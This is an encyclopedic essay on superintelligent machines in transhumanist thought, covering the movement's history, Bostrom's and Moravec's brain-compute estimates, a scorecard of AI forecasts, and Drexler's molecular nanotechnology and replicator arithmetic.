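# Superintelligent machines in transhumanist thought

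## What is transhumanism, and where do superintelligent machines fit in it?

Transhumanism is the view that the human condition can be changed and that people may rightly use technology to change it. Transhumanists want to slow or reverse ageing, improve memory and intellect, gain more control over mood, and eventually let those who wish become "posthuman", with capacities far beyond those of anyone now alive. They predict that technology will make such changes possible, perhaps soon, and believe that people should be free to make them. Superintelligent machines, artificial minds that outclass the best human minds in nearly every field, entered transhumanist discussion as part of these predictions, as one of several inventions that might transform human life or end it.

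The philosopher Max More wrote the movement's standard definition in 1990 and repeated it in *Re: Definitions for Transhumanism*, an April 1998 message to a mailing list. It covers any philosophy of life whose aim is for "intelligent life" to keep evolving, and to evolve faster, beyond its present human form and limits, through science and technology and guided by life-promoting values. Read literally, "intelligent life" rather than "humanity" leaves room for machines that carry on the process without us, though More mentions none. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he later granted that it was "a little daring" to write of one philosophy, since people had come to hold the view in different forms.

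### From Haldane to the World Transhumanist Association

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Nick Bostrom (2005) traces the wish to escape human limits back to Gilgamesh, but he starts the modern history in 1923, when the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*. Haldane predicted a rich society that would use genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer and would gestate fetuses in artificial wombs. He also expected disgust, writing that every biological invention at first strikes people as a perversion. In 1929, J. D. Bernal speculated about space colonies and bionic implants in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*.

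The name "transhumanism" came into English use through the biologist Julian Huxley, but writers have had trouble dating it. Bostrom traced the word to a 1927 book in the original 2005 text of his history, but the later reprint gives the date as 1957. Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found a private note Huxley wrote on 11 February 1951. In it he took the idea from a line in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and asked whether "Transhumanism" might suit "the religion of the future". He used the word publicly in lectures in Washington that April. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already written of *transhumanisme* in 1937, and the Canadian W. D. Lighthall of transhumanism in 1940.

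Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), which made the word known, does not mention thinking machines. Huxley hoped for "man remaining man, but transcending himself" through education, more beautiful towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to limit population growth. He also wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity", a phrase that is hard to separate from his long service in the Eugenics Society, which he became president of two years later. Writers disagree about whether he is an ancestor of the present movement. Dunér argues that he shaped its central vision, in which humanity takes charge of its own evolution, while More credits him with the word but denies that he built a philosophy on it. The transhumanist Natasha Vita-More calls the supposed connection a misunderstanding. The dispute matters little to the history of superintelligence. The closest Huxley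 comes to the idea in Dunér's account is at a 1963 symposium, where the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed that people "plug in to each other intellectually" by machine and Huxley replied that he was greatly interested.

Two more enthusiasts came between Huxley and the organised movement. In the early 1960s Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched cryonics, the practice of freezing the newly dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them. F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught futurist courses at the New School in New York and published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989. He used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, a link to posthumanity, and his signs of the condition included prostheses, in vitro fertilisation, cosmetic surgery and constant travel. Bostrom notes that nobody ever explained why cosmetic surgery or frequent flying should bring a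 person closer to posthumanity.

During the 1970s and 1980s, separate groups pursued life extension, cryonics, space colonisation and futurism, often without much contact. More and Tom Morrow gave them a common meeting place by starting *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Extropianism, the Californian branch of transhumanism that formed around More's principles, prized boundless expansion, self-transformation and "spontaneous order", and had a clear libertarian flavour that More later toned down. Bostrom thinks the institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences. He says the quality of the messages varied wildly, but the best were well ahead of anything in print on what future technologies might do.

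Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views and a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It is now called Humanity+.

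### Ten prospects and a postulate

In the association's first year, Bostrom also wrote an introduction for newcomers, *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998). In it he attacks the assumption, which he finds in nearly all political thinking and futurology, that human nature stays the same while tools and institutions change. He counters it with ten prospects. The table lists them in his order, with his view at the time of how near each one was or what it would take.

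| Prospect | Bostrom's estimate in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines | Perhaps within a few decades, on the arguments of "several commentators" |
| Lifelong emotional well-being | Mild forms already open to a minority who respond well to antidepressants |
| Personality pills | Possible "shortly", through drugs and gene therapy |
| Space colonisation | Technically feasible already, but far too expensive |
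| Molecular nanotechnology | Not within a couple of years; perhaps in the first few decades of the 21st century |
| Vastly extended life spans | No date; gene therapy may be enough, or nothing short of nanotechnology |
| Extinction of intelligent life | No date; terrorists with nanotechnology are his main new example |
| The interconnected world | Under way, through the Internet |
| Uploading | No date; probably requires mature nanotechnology |
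| Reanimation of cryonics patients | No date; probably requires mature nanotechnology |

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of objects to atomic precision by molecular machines. Its central device, the assembler, would position atoms or reactive molecules one by one to build almost any structure that chemistry permits, including copies of itself. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Uploading is the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer. It would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to recover its network of neurons, combining the scan with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and running the resulting simulation on a powerful computer. If this worked, it would produce a software mind with the person's memories, which could live in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether that mind would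 be conscious and whether it would be the original person or only a copy.

Most of the connections between items on this list involve nanotechnology. Uploading and cryonics depend on it, long life may too, and it is the main new threat of human extinction. Superintelligence comes first on the list, but Bostrom does not tie any other prospect to it or name it among the causes of extinction. Readers familiar with present debates about AI will find that last omission odd, and Bostrom soon corrected it.

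Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has lasted better. In 1998 he defined it as any artificial intelligence that could outdo "the best human brains" in almost every field, and he counted social skills, practical wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess would not qualify, nor would a machine that surpassed all scientists at science but handled people badly. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition keeps the requirement of breadth but is no longer restricted to artificial intelligence, so an uploaded mind or a biologically enhanced brain could qualify. It also adds a requirement that the margin be large, but measures it against humans in general rather than the best human brains. Most writers combine the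 two definitions and mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field.

Bostrom's Technology Postulate is the hypothesis that several of the ten prospects, or other equally profound changes, will become feasible within about seventy years (by about 2068), "possibly much sooner". He wrote that transhumanists often take the postulate for granted, but that it is a falsifiable hypothesis, not an article of faith. As worded, though, it would be hard to falsify. It doesn't specify how many changes count as "several", nobody has a measure for "equally profound", and by his own account space colonisation was already feasible and the interconnected world had begun. Someone could accept the postulate and still expect no superintelligent machine by 2068, or ever, so specific forecasts about machines need their own arguments.

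### Singularity, intelligence explosion and existential risk

The word "singularity" does not appear in the 1998 essay, although transhumanists had been using it for years. It has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the broad sense, a singularity is a point past which change is too fast or too deep to foresee, whatever causes it. This sense goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about technological change so rapid that it seemed to approach a point beyond which human affairs "could not continue" as we know them.

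Bostrom explains in his history that people now often use the term in a narrower sense, to mean the prediction that self-improving artificial intelligence will bring radical change within a very short time. He credits the first clear statement of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the systems that do AI research, including itself. This could happen without an explosion, because the improvements might come slowly or run into limits. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in 1993, when he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

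Transhumanists disagreed about whether to expect a singularity. In 2005 Bostrom wrote that some saw it as a likely scenario, while others thought it more probable that progress in AI would never produce very sudden and dramatic changes. He did not take a side or say how many people held each view. Someone who expected gradual progress could still want longer life and better memory as much as any other transhumanist, so it is a mistake to treat transhumanism and belief in the singularity as one doctrine, as popular accounts tend to do.

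Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. It means a risk that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. The term therefore covers more than extinction, since it would include humanity surviving forever under a tyranny that stunted its development. Bostrom's catalogue of these risks that year ranked dangers from nanotechnology and superintelligence high, which closed the gap in the 1998 list within four years. In a postscript added to the essay in September 2001, he had already written that his focus had shifted towards details, obstacles and downsides. Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar, was working on how to build an AI whose goals would be friendly to humans. Researchers now call the general problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend "alignment".

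### Does transhumanism need the machines?

Bostrom argued in 2005 that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies" as superintelligence, assemblers and uploading. He pointed to less radical technologies that already existed or that he expected within a few decades, including genetic screening of embryos, drugs for memory and concentration, prosthetics, anti-ageing medicine and closer links between people and computers. He argued that together these could profoundly change the human condition as they matured. He described the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement safely available to all persons, which can be pursued as soon as any enhancement works.

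The argument succeeds for the moral half of transhumanism. The question of whether people should be free to take a memory drug arises as soon as an effective one exists, and forecasts about machines don't bear on it. The argument is weaker for the forecasting half. In 1998 Bostrom said that transhumanist philosophy springs from awareness of the Technology Postulate, which is about profound change, so without superintelligent machines that change would have to come from something else. The postulate's loose wording helps, because many modest enhancements might together be "equally profound". But they might only produce healthier people who live somewhat longer and are otherwise much like us, and transhumanism would then be hard to tell apart from ordinary support for medical progress.

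Bostrom also argued that even someone who thought the radical technologies improbable in the near term should take them seriously, because their effects would be so extreme. This argument works without confidence about when the technologies will arrive, as long as the chance that they will is more than negligible.

Superintelligence is also hard to fit into an agenda of personal choice. People can decide for themselves whether to take a drug, but a machine that outclassed everyone would change the world even for those who never wanted it. Bostrom recognised this difference in his reply to the bioethicist George Annas and his colleagues, who had proposed making inheritable genetic modification a "crime against humanity". He rejected the charge for gene therapy that improves health or memory. But if it became possible to create a single entity that could destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent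 machine, he thought the charge could apply to anyone who did so without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features.

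## Why did transhumanists expect machines to surpass people, and were their dates right?

Most transhumanists who predicted a date for superintelligence based it on hardware. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then used the falling price of computers to project the year in which machines would match it. They also had to argue that the software would be ready by about the same time. Their projections of computing power have been fairly accurate, but their forecasts of machine intelligence have a mixed record, and some are too vague to score.

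### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, because scientists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second.

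Multiplying by 100,000 is the riskiest step, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. If he had scaled by the number of neurons, using the counts in the same paper (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), he would have multiplied by only 1,000 and got an answer a hundred times smaller.

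Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second while playing, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison adds little support to his estimate.

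In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a second estimate of the brain's processing power, starting from individual neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, signals crossing each synapse about 100 times a second, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and duplicate one another's work. He therefore used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end of his range.

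The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil's estimate fell between the two. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second. He used 10¹⁶ in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and has since lowered his estimate to 10¹⁴.

### Reading off a date

These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the difference had a limited effect on the predicted dates because the forecasters expected computing power to grow exponentially. They relied on Moore's law, which in its loose form holds that the computing power available at a given price doubles every eighteen months to two years. If speed doubles every *d* years, it takes *d* × log₂(*R*/*S*) years to get from speed *S* to speed *R*. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of 10¹⁴ and about sixteen short of 10¹⁷.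 With a doubling time of twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He noted that a tenfold error in the upper estimate would shift its date by only three to five years.

A big enough error in estimating the brain's computing power would still have mattered. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, describes a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about fifty years at eighteen months each. Vinge doubted that hardware would keep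 improving that long without machines intelligent enough to help design it.

Moravec thought AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. Matching the brain with a supercomputer would not be enough, he argued, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, when he expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold and cut the budget to $1,000, but his date hardly moved because new data showed that the price of computing was falling faster than before.

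Both hardware forecasts held up. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well within his window for the lower estimate. Kurzweil told Science Friday, in an interview about his 2024 book, that an inflation-adjusted dollar now buys about 135 billion calculations a second. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 1.35 × 10¹⁴, slightly more than Moravec's forecast required and some years before his deadline. This assumes that a calculation on a modern chip does as much useful work as one of Moravec's instructions. Moravec also specified 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each synapse, and $1,000 buys far less working memory than that.

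Kurzweil based his date of 2045 for the singularity on a projection of the world's computing capacity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers will then add 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so a year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for choosing a billion. If machines that equal humanity's capacity do not transform the world in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the change should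 wait until they have a billion times as much. At the same rate of growth, a threshold of a thousand times would have put the singularity in the 2030s.

### The missing software

Blue Gene/L also exposed the weak step in the argument, which was that nobody knew what program would make such a computer intelligent. It was the fastest computer in the world and had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Bostrom wrote in the same postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

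Researchers had disagreed for decades about how much computing power mattered. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were hopelessly slow. He pointed out that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines as their money ran short. When their computers got faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country.

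Chess was his best comparison. Computer companies kept lending chess programmers large machines, and the programs improved steadily until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. This is good evidence that faster hardware helps once people know a method that can use it. Chess programs could search through possible moves, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but nobody had a comparable method for giving machines common sense.

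Moravec and Bostrom both expected machines to learn what programmers could not write. Moravec had noticed that programs relied less on hand-written rules as computers got faster. The first good programs for reading printed text used hand-built shape detectors, but programs on machines ten times faster could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He thought the brain must work in a similar way, since the human genome's few billion bits are far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. He also expected large computers "at the factory" to train on huge amounts of data and the results to be copied into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way. This practice undercuts his claim that nobody would devote an expensive supercomputer to AI, because a company can spread the cost of training over millions of users.

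Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the learning methods. He cited experiments in which the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets became sensitive to visual features after researchers rerouted its input, and others in which people blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. He reasoned that if one region of cortex can take over another's work, the brain may depend on little inborn detail and a few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three. His "wild guess" was that by 2012 scientists would know enough to copy these rules.

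They did not, and AI researchers made great progress without them. Bostrom had played down backpropagation, a method that adjusts each connection in an artificial neural network according to its share of the network's error. He thought it worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he could not see where the detailed correct answers it needs would come from in most real situations. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained with backpropagation and have billions of connections. Existing text supplies the correct answers, since the models are trained to predict each next word. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had come closer. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", though he also thought its designers would need to understand the brain or human thought better.

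Experts did not foresee this much more clearly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 people, most of them AI researchers, picked the approaches likely to contribute most to human-like machine ability. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent. Artificial neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 per cent and large datasets 36 per cent.

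Kurzweil was more confident that neuroscience would provide the software. He expected it about a decade after the hardware, because brain scanners and databases of brain data were improving exponentially. AI Impacts notes that he never converted these trends into a rate of software progress, so his argument does not establish that the software would be ready on time. Scientists' understanding of the brain may also grow more slowly than their data.

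Uploading seemed to avoid the need to understand how the brain thinks. Engineers would only have to copy a brain accurately enough, just as a person can photocopy a book without understanding it. Bostrom described this as an extreme form of building intelligence from the bottom up. An upload on a fast computer would at first be a human mind running at higher speed, which he called weakly superintelligent. Its makers might then improve its structure until it also thought better than a human.

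Copying a brain without a theory of how it works requires much more computing, as well as the scanning that Bostrom left to nanotechnology. He estimated the computing from the Blue Brain project, which began in 2005 to simulate a small column of cortex in fine detail. At that level of detail, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, some 200,000 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil's figure for copying a particular person was also about 10¹⁹. Partial success might also make a full copy unnecessary, because researchers who had learned enough to build a crude copy of a brain could use the same knowledge to build AI that only borrows from the brain.

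People close to the transhumanist circle were the most enthusiastic about uploading. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46 per cent of respondents from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, the technical name for uploading, as one of the most promising approaches. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, and today's AI systems were developed without the method.

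The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, considered what would happen if researchers found the missing software method only after computing had become cheap. Large numbers of human-equivalent machines could then appear almost at once, because a shortage of hardware would no longer limit them.

### The record of the dates

The table sets out the main forecasts. Good's appears in a passage that Vinge quoted in 1993.

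| Forecast | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" that people will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years; he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030 | The thirty years ended in 2023 without it; the outer limit is still open |
| Moravec, 1998, on hardware | Home computers that match the brain's computing power before 2030 | Met for speed on his estimate, but not for memory |
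| Moravec, 1998, on intelligence | Machines that equal people at everything within about half a century | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A "case for believing" in superintelligence by about 2033 | Open; in 2008 he put the chance below 50 per cent |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open; close on a lenient test |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open, with no agreed test |

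Good's forecast is the easiest to judge because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". No machine did that by the end of 2000, and none does it now. AI systems in October 2026 outperform most specialists on many written tests of mathematics and programming, but they have several serious weaknesses, any one of which is enough to fail Good's definition.

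Vinge's forecast is harder to judge. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates. But he did not say how to recognise greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought might be a computer, a network that "wakes up" together with its users, a biologically improved brain, or a person working so closely with a computer that others could reasonably call the pair superhuman. He also wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose reading his forecast was almost true when he made it. But he plainly meant that superhuman minds would take over the making of progress, and that had not happened when the thirty years ended.

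Moravec's forecast about intelligence can't be fully judged until about 2050, the date he also gave in *Rise of the Robots*. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The order has held up fairly well. Machines can now prove new theorems, while no robot has a person's all-round dexterity. The exception is conversation, which he expected to be among the last abilities computers would master. They became fluent in written conversation long before they could reliably clear a table.

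Kurzweil's date of 2029 has come closest among the forecasts of machine intelligence. He bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which an examiner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and cannot reliably tell which is which. Chatbots can already mislead many people in a short conversation, so the result depends heavily on how long the test lasts and how expert the examiners are. According to Losey's summary in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), Kurzweil thought that systems such as ChatGPT still fell short of general intelligence because they forgot earlier parts of long exchanges, lacked common sense and missed social cues such as tone of voice.

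Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping his date. Müller and Bostrom observe that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever they are made. Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away in 2005, and he kept it in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, when it was only five years away. Many experts had been far more doubtful. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. Kurzweil deserves less credit for the method he predicted, because he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and if a machine does pass the Turing test by 2029, it will almost certainly have learned from text.

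Even a clear pass would not show that machines had reached "human level" in a broader sense. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase in their survey because they found it elusive and it put some researchers off. They asked instead when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Their question was more definite, but one expert complained that he could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. A machine could meet one standard well before the other. AI that could do all office work but no physical work might cover a large share of the professions and still be unable to do the jobs of most of the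 world's workers.

The prediction for 2045 has the same problem, and Kurzweil has made it worse by describing the event in different ways. In 2005 he tied it to the computers produced in a single year having a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In his 2024 book he wrote, "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045" (quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*). Factories could make enough chips to meet the first description without anyone having extended their mind.

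## What did molecular nanotechnology have to do with superintelligence?

Transhumanists expected nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to speed each other up. Machines that built things with atomic precision would produce computers powerful enough for superintelligence and instruments fine enough to scan a brain. Intelligent machines would then design what the molecular machines built. Eric Drexler described both effects in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Today's AI runs on ordinary silicon chips and did not need nanotechnology. The idea that AI would design what molecular machines build survives in arguments about AI risk, where nanotechnology is often the way a superintelligence would quickly gain physical power.

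### How an assembler would work

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing reactive substances in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed holding the reactive molecules and pushing them together at a chosen spot, which he called mechanosynthesis. Cells already do something similar when they make proteins: the ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. An assembler would also follow a sequence of instructions, but Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that it could place each new piece anywhere in three dimensions and form several kinds of chemical bond, while the ribosome forms only one.

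The assembler in *Engines* is a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape, as early computers read punched paper, and the tape directs the arm's movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in fuel and groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place. Drexler assumed the arm could do this a million times a second. He thought this rate was modest because some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to move back and forth about fifty million times as fast.

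In *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book that followed, Drexler designed a larger arm, 100 nanometres long and made of about 4 million atoms. It had to be stiff, because heat makes every molecule shake, and an arm that shook too far would start a reaction in the wrong place. He calculated that it might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations, and he needed a rate roughly that low. At one error in a million operations, a machine of a billion atoms, built in a billion operations, would contain about a thousand errors. At the rate he calculated, only about one such machine in a million would contain an error.

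Drexler accepted neither part of the popular accounts that often describe the assembler as a machine that can build anything, atom by atom. He wrote in *Engines* that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. In a 1990 reply to the science journalist Simson Garfinkel, whose *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) had opened their debate, he said that his own language had sometimes suggested atom-by-atom construction, but that a typical operation would be a more complicated reaction that added one or several atoms.

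### From one replicator to a tonne

An assembler that can build other things might also build another assembler. With a tape reader, a simple computer and some spare arms, it would become a replicator. Drexler estimated that the parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms and rounded up to a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Freitas and Merkle reprint his calculation, in which one replicator in a bottle of chemicals becomes 68 billion in ten hours and the population weighs a ton in less than a day.

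If all the atoms are carbon, a replicator of a billion atoms weighs 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams. After *n* rounds of copying there are 2ⁿ replicators, and they weigh a tonne (10⁶ grams) in total once 2ⁿ reaches 5 × 10¹⁹, which happens during the 66th round.

| Time | Rounds of copying | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.00000000000002 grams |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
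| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |

After ten hours the replicators together are barely visible, and eight hours later they weigh more than a tonne. A first replicator ten times as heavy would reach a tonne only three or four rounds sooner, so its size matters little. The copying time matters more. If each copy took a day, reaching a tonne would take about 66 days. Growth also depends on supplies. In the last round the replicators would have to take in more than 700 kilograms of suitable chemicals in 17 minutes and get rid of the heat. If the doubling continued, they would outweigh the Earth twenty hours later, so in practice materials or energy would run out first.

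Copying would also make the products cheap. Manufactured goods cost more than their materials partly because factories are expensive and cannot build more factories. If the machinery could make more machinery, the cost of a product would fall towards the cost of its materials and energy. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* adds that developing the technology and each new product would still be expensive. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) estimated that raw materials, at a dollar per kilogram, would be the main cost, so solar-electric sheeting would cost about one cent per square metre and a laptop with a billion processors about ten cents, before shipping.

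By then Drexler no longer wanted microscopic replicators, which he had concluded would be "needlessly complex and inefficient". In *Nanosystems* he analysed a desktop factory instead. Its smallest machines would join molecules into blocks, and larger machines would join those into progressively bigger blocks. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he estimates that if each machine joined a thousand pieces, ten levels of assembly would lead from molecules to a car. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a similar machine that would run on electricity and simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane. The new design kept most of the economic promise. Drexler expected a 10-kilogram factory to make its own weight of products in hours or less. If the products included more factories, seven rounds of copying would turn 10 kilograms into 1.28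 tonnes.

All of this depends on somebody building the first machine without an assembler. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, suggested starting with proteins, since chemists who could design them could make molecular machinery that positions reactive groups precisely. By 2006 he had added DNA to the plan, because researchers could already fold it into precise frameworks of a million atoms. Proteins would attach to chosen places on a framework and hold stiffer components, and each generation of tools would build the next. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who led the Nanofactory Collaboration, preferred to build with diamond from the start, placing carbon atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms.

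### Faster computers and faster engineers

If built, Drexler's designs would provide far more computing power than anyone expected from silicon. *Nanosystems* describes mechanical computers in which molecular rods slide and block one another to perform logic. A machine the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, would perform about 10²¹ instructions a second. That is ten million times Moravec's estimate for a human brain, and enough to simulate about fifty brains in as much detail as the Blue Brain simulation. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took up the same idea in his foreword to *Engines*, where he imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Garfinkel that some of the structures Drexler had drawn for his rod computers were chemically impossible,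 though he thought the wider project was useful to chemistry.

Nanotechnology's other contribution was brain scanning. In the chapter "Thinking Machines", Drexler proposed molecular instruments that would map a brain's neurons. In his 1998 list, Bostrom made uploading depend on nanotechnology for this step. Drexler also argued that a brain rebuilt from electronic parts would run about a million times faster than a living one, because electronic signals travel about a million times as fast as nerve impulses. At that speed, a year of thinking would take about half a minute.

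In the same chapter, Drexler explained what AI would do for nanotechnology. He separated "technical AI", for solving problems about the physical world, from "social AI", for dealing with people. An automated engineer would not have to pass the Turing test. His main example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed a fleet for a war game and won a national tournament against human players. Drexler expected successors of such programs to design molecular machinery, test the designs in simulation and pass the good ones to assemblers. Engineers could prepare designs before the first assembler existed, so that many products would be ready to build when it did.

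Drexler based his case for doing so much in advance on a distinction between science and engineering. Nobody can predict what scientists will discover, but engineers can work out what known physical laws permit, as they did for rockets long before anyone reached the Moon. A fast enough designer could do most of the work in simulation if building assemblers is mostly engineering in this sense, but would have to wait for experiments if it depends on facts about surfaces and tools that nobody yet knows.

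AI has advanced without molecular nanotechnology, which settles half of the supposed dependence between the two. In 2006 Drexler wrote that machine intelligence was still waiting for "new ideas", and the ideas that worked needed large amounts of data and conventional chips. Chip makers reached very small dimensions by projecting patterns onto silicon with light, without using assemblers. Anyone who still expects AI and nanotechnology to reinforce each other must therefore expect AI to start the process.

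### Accidents, weapons and shields

Drexler was one of the first writers to treat these technologies as a threat to human survival. In "Engines of Destruction", he warned that tough replicators able to live on almost anything might accidentally outcompete bacteria and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He took deliberate use at least as seriously. States have always needed people as workers and soldiers, but a government with assemblers and advanced AI might need neither. It could win wars with its new machines and then ignore or discard its own population.

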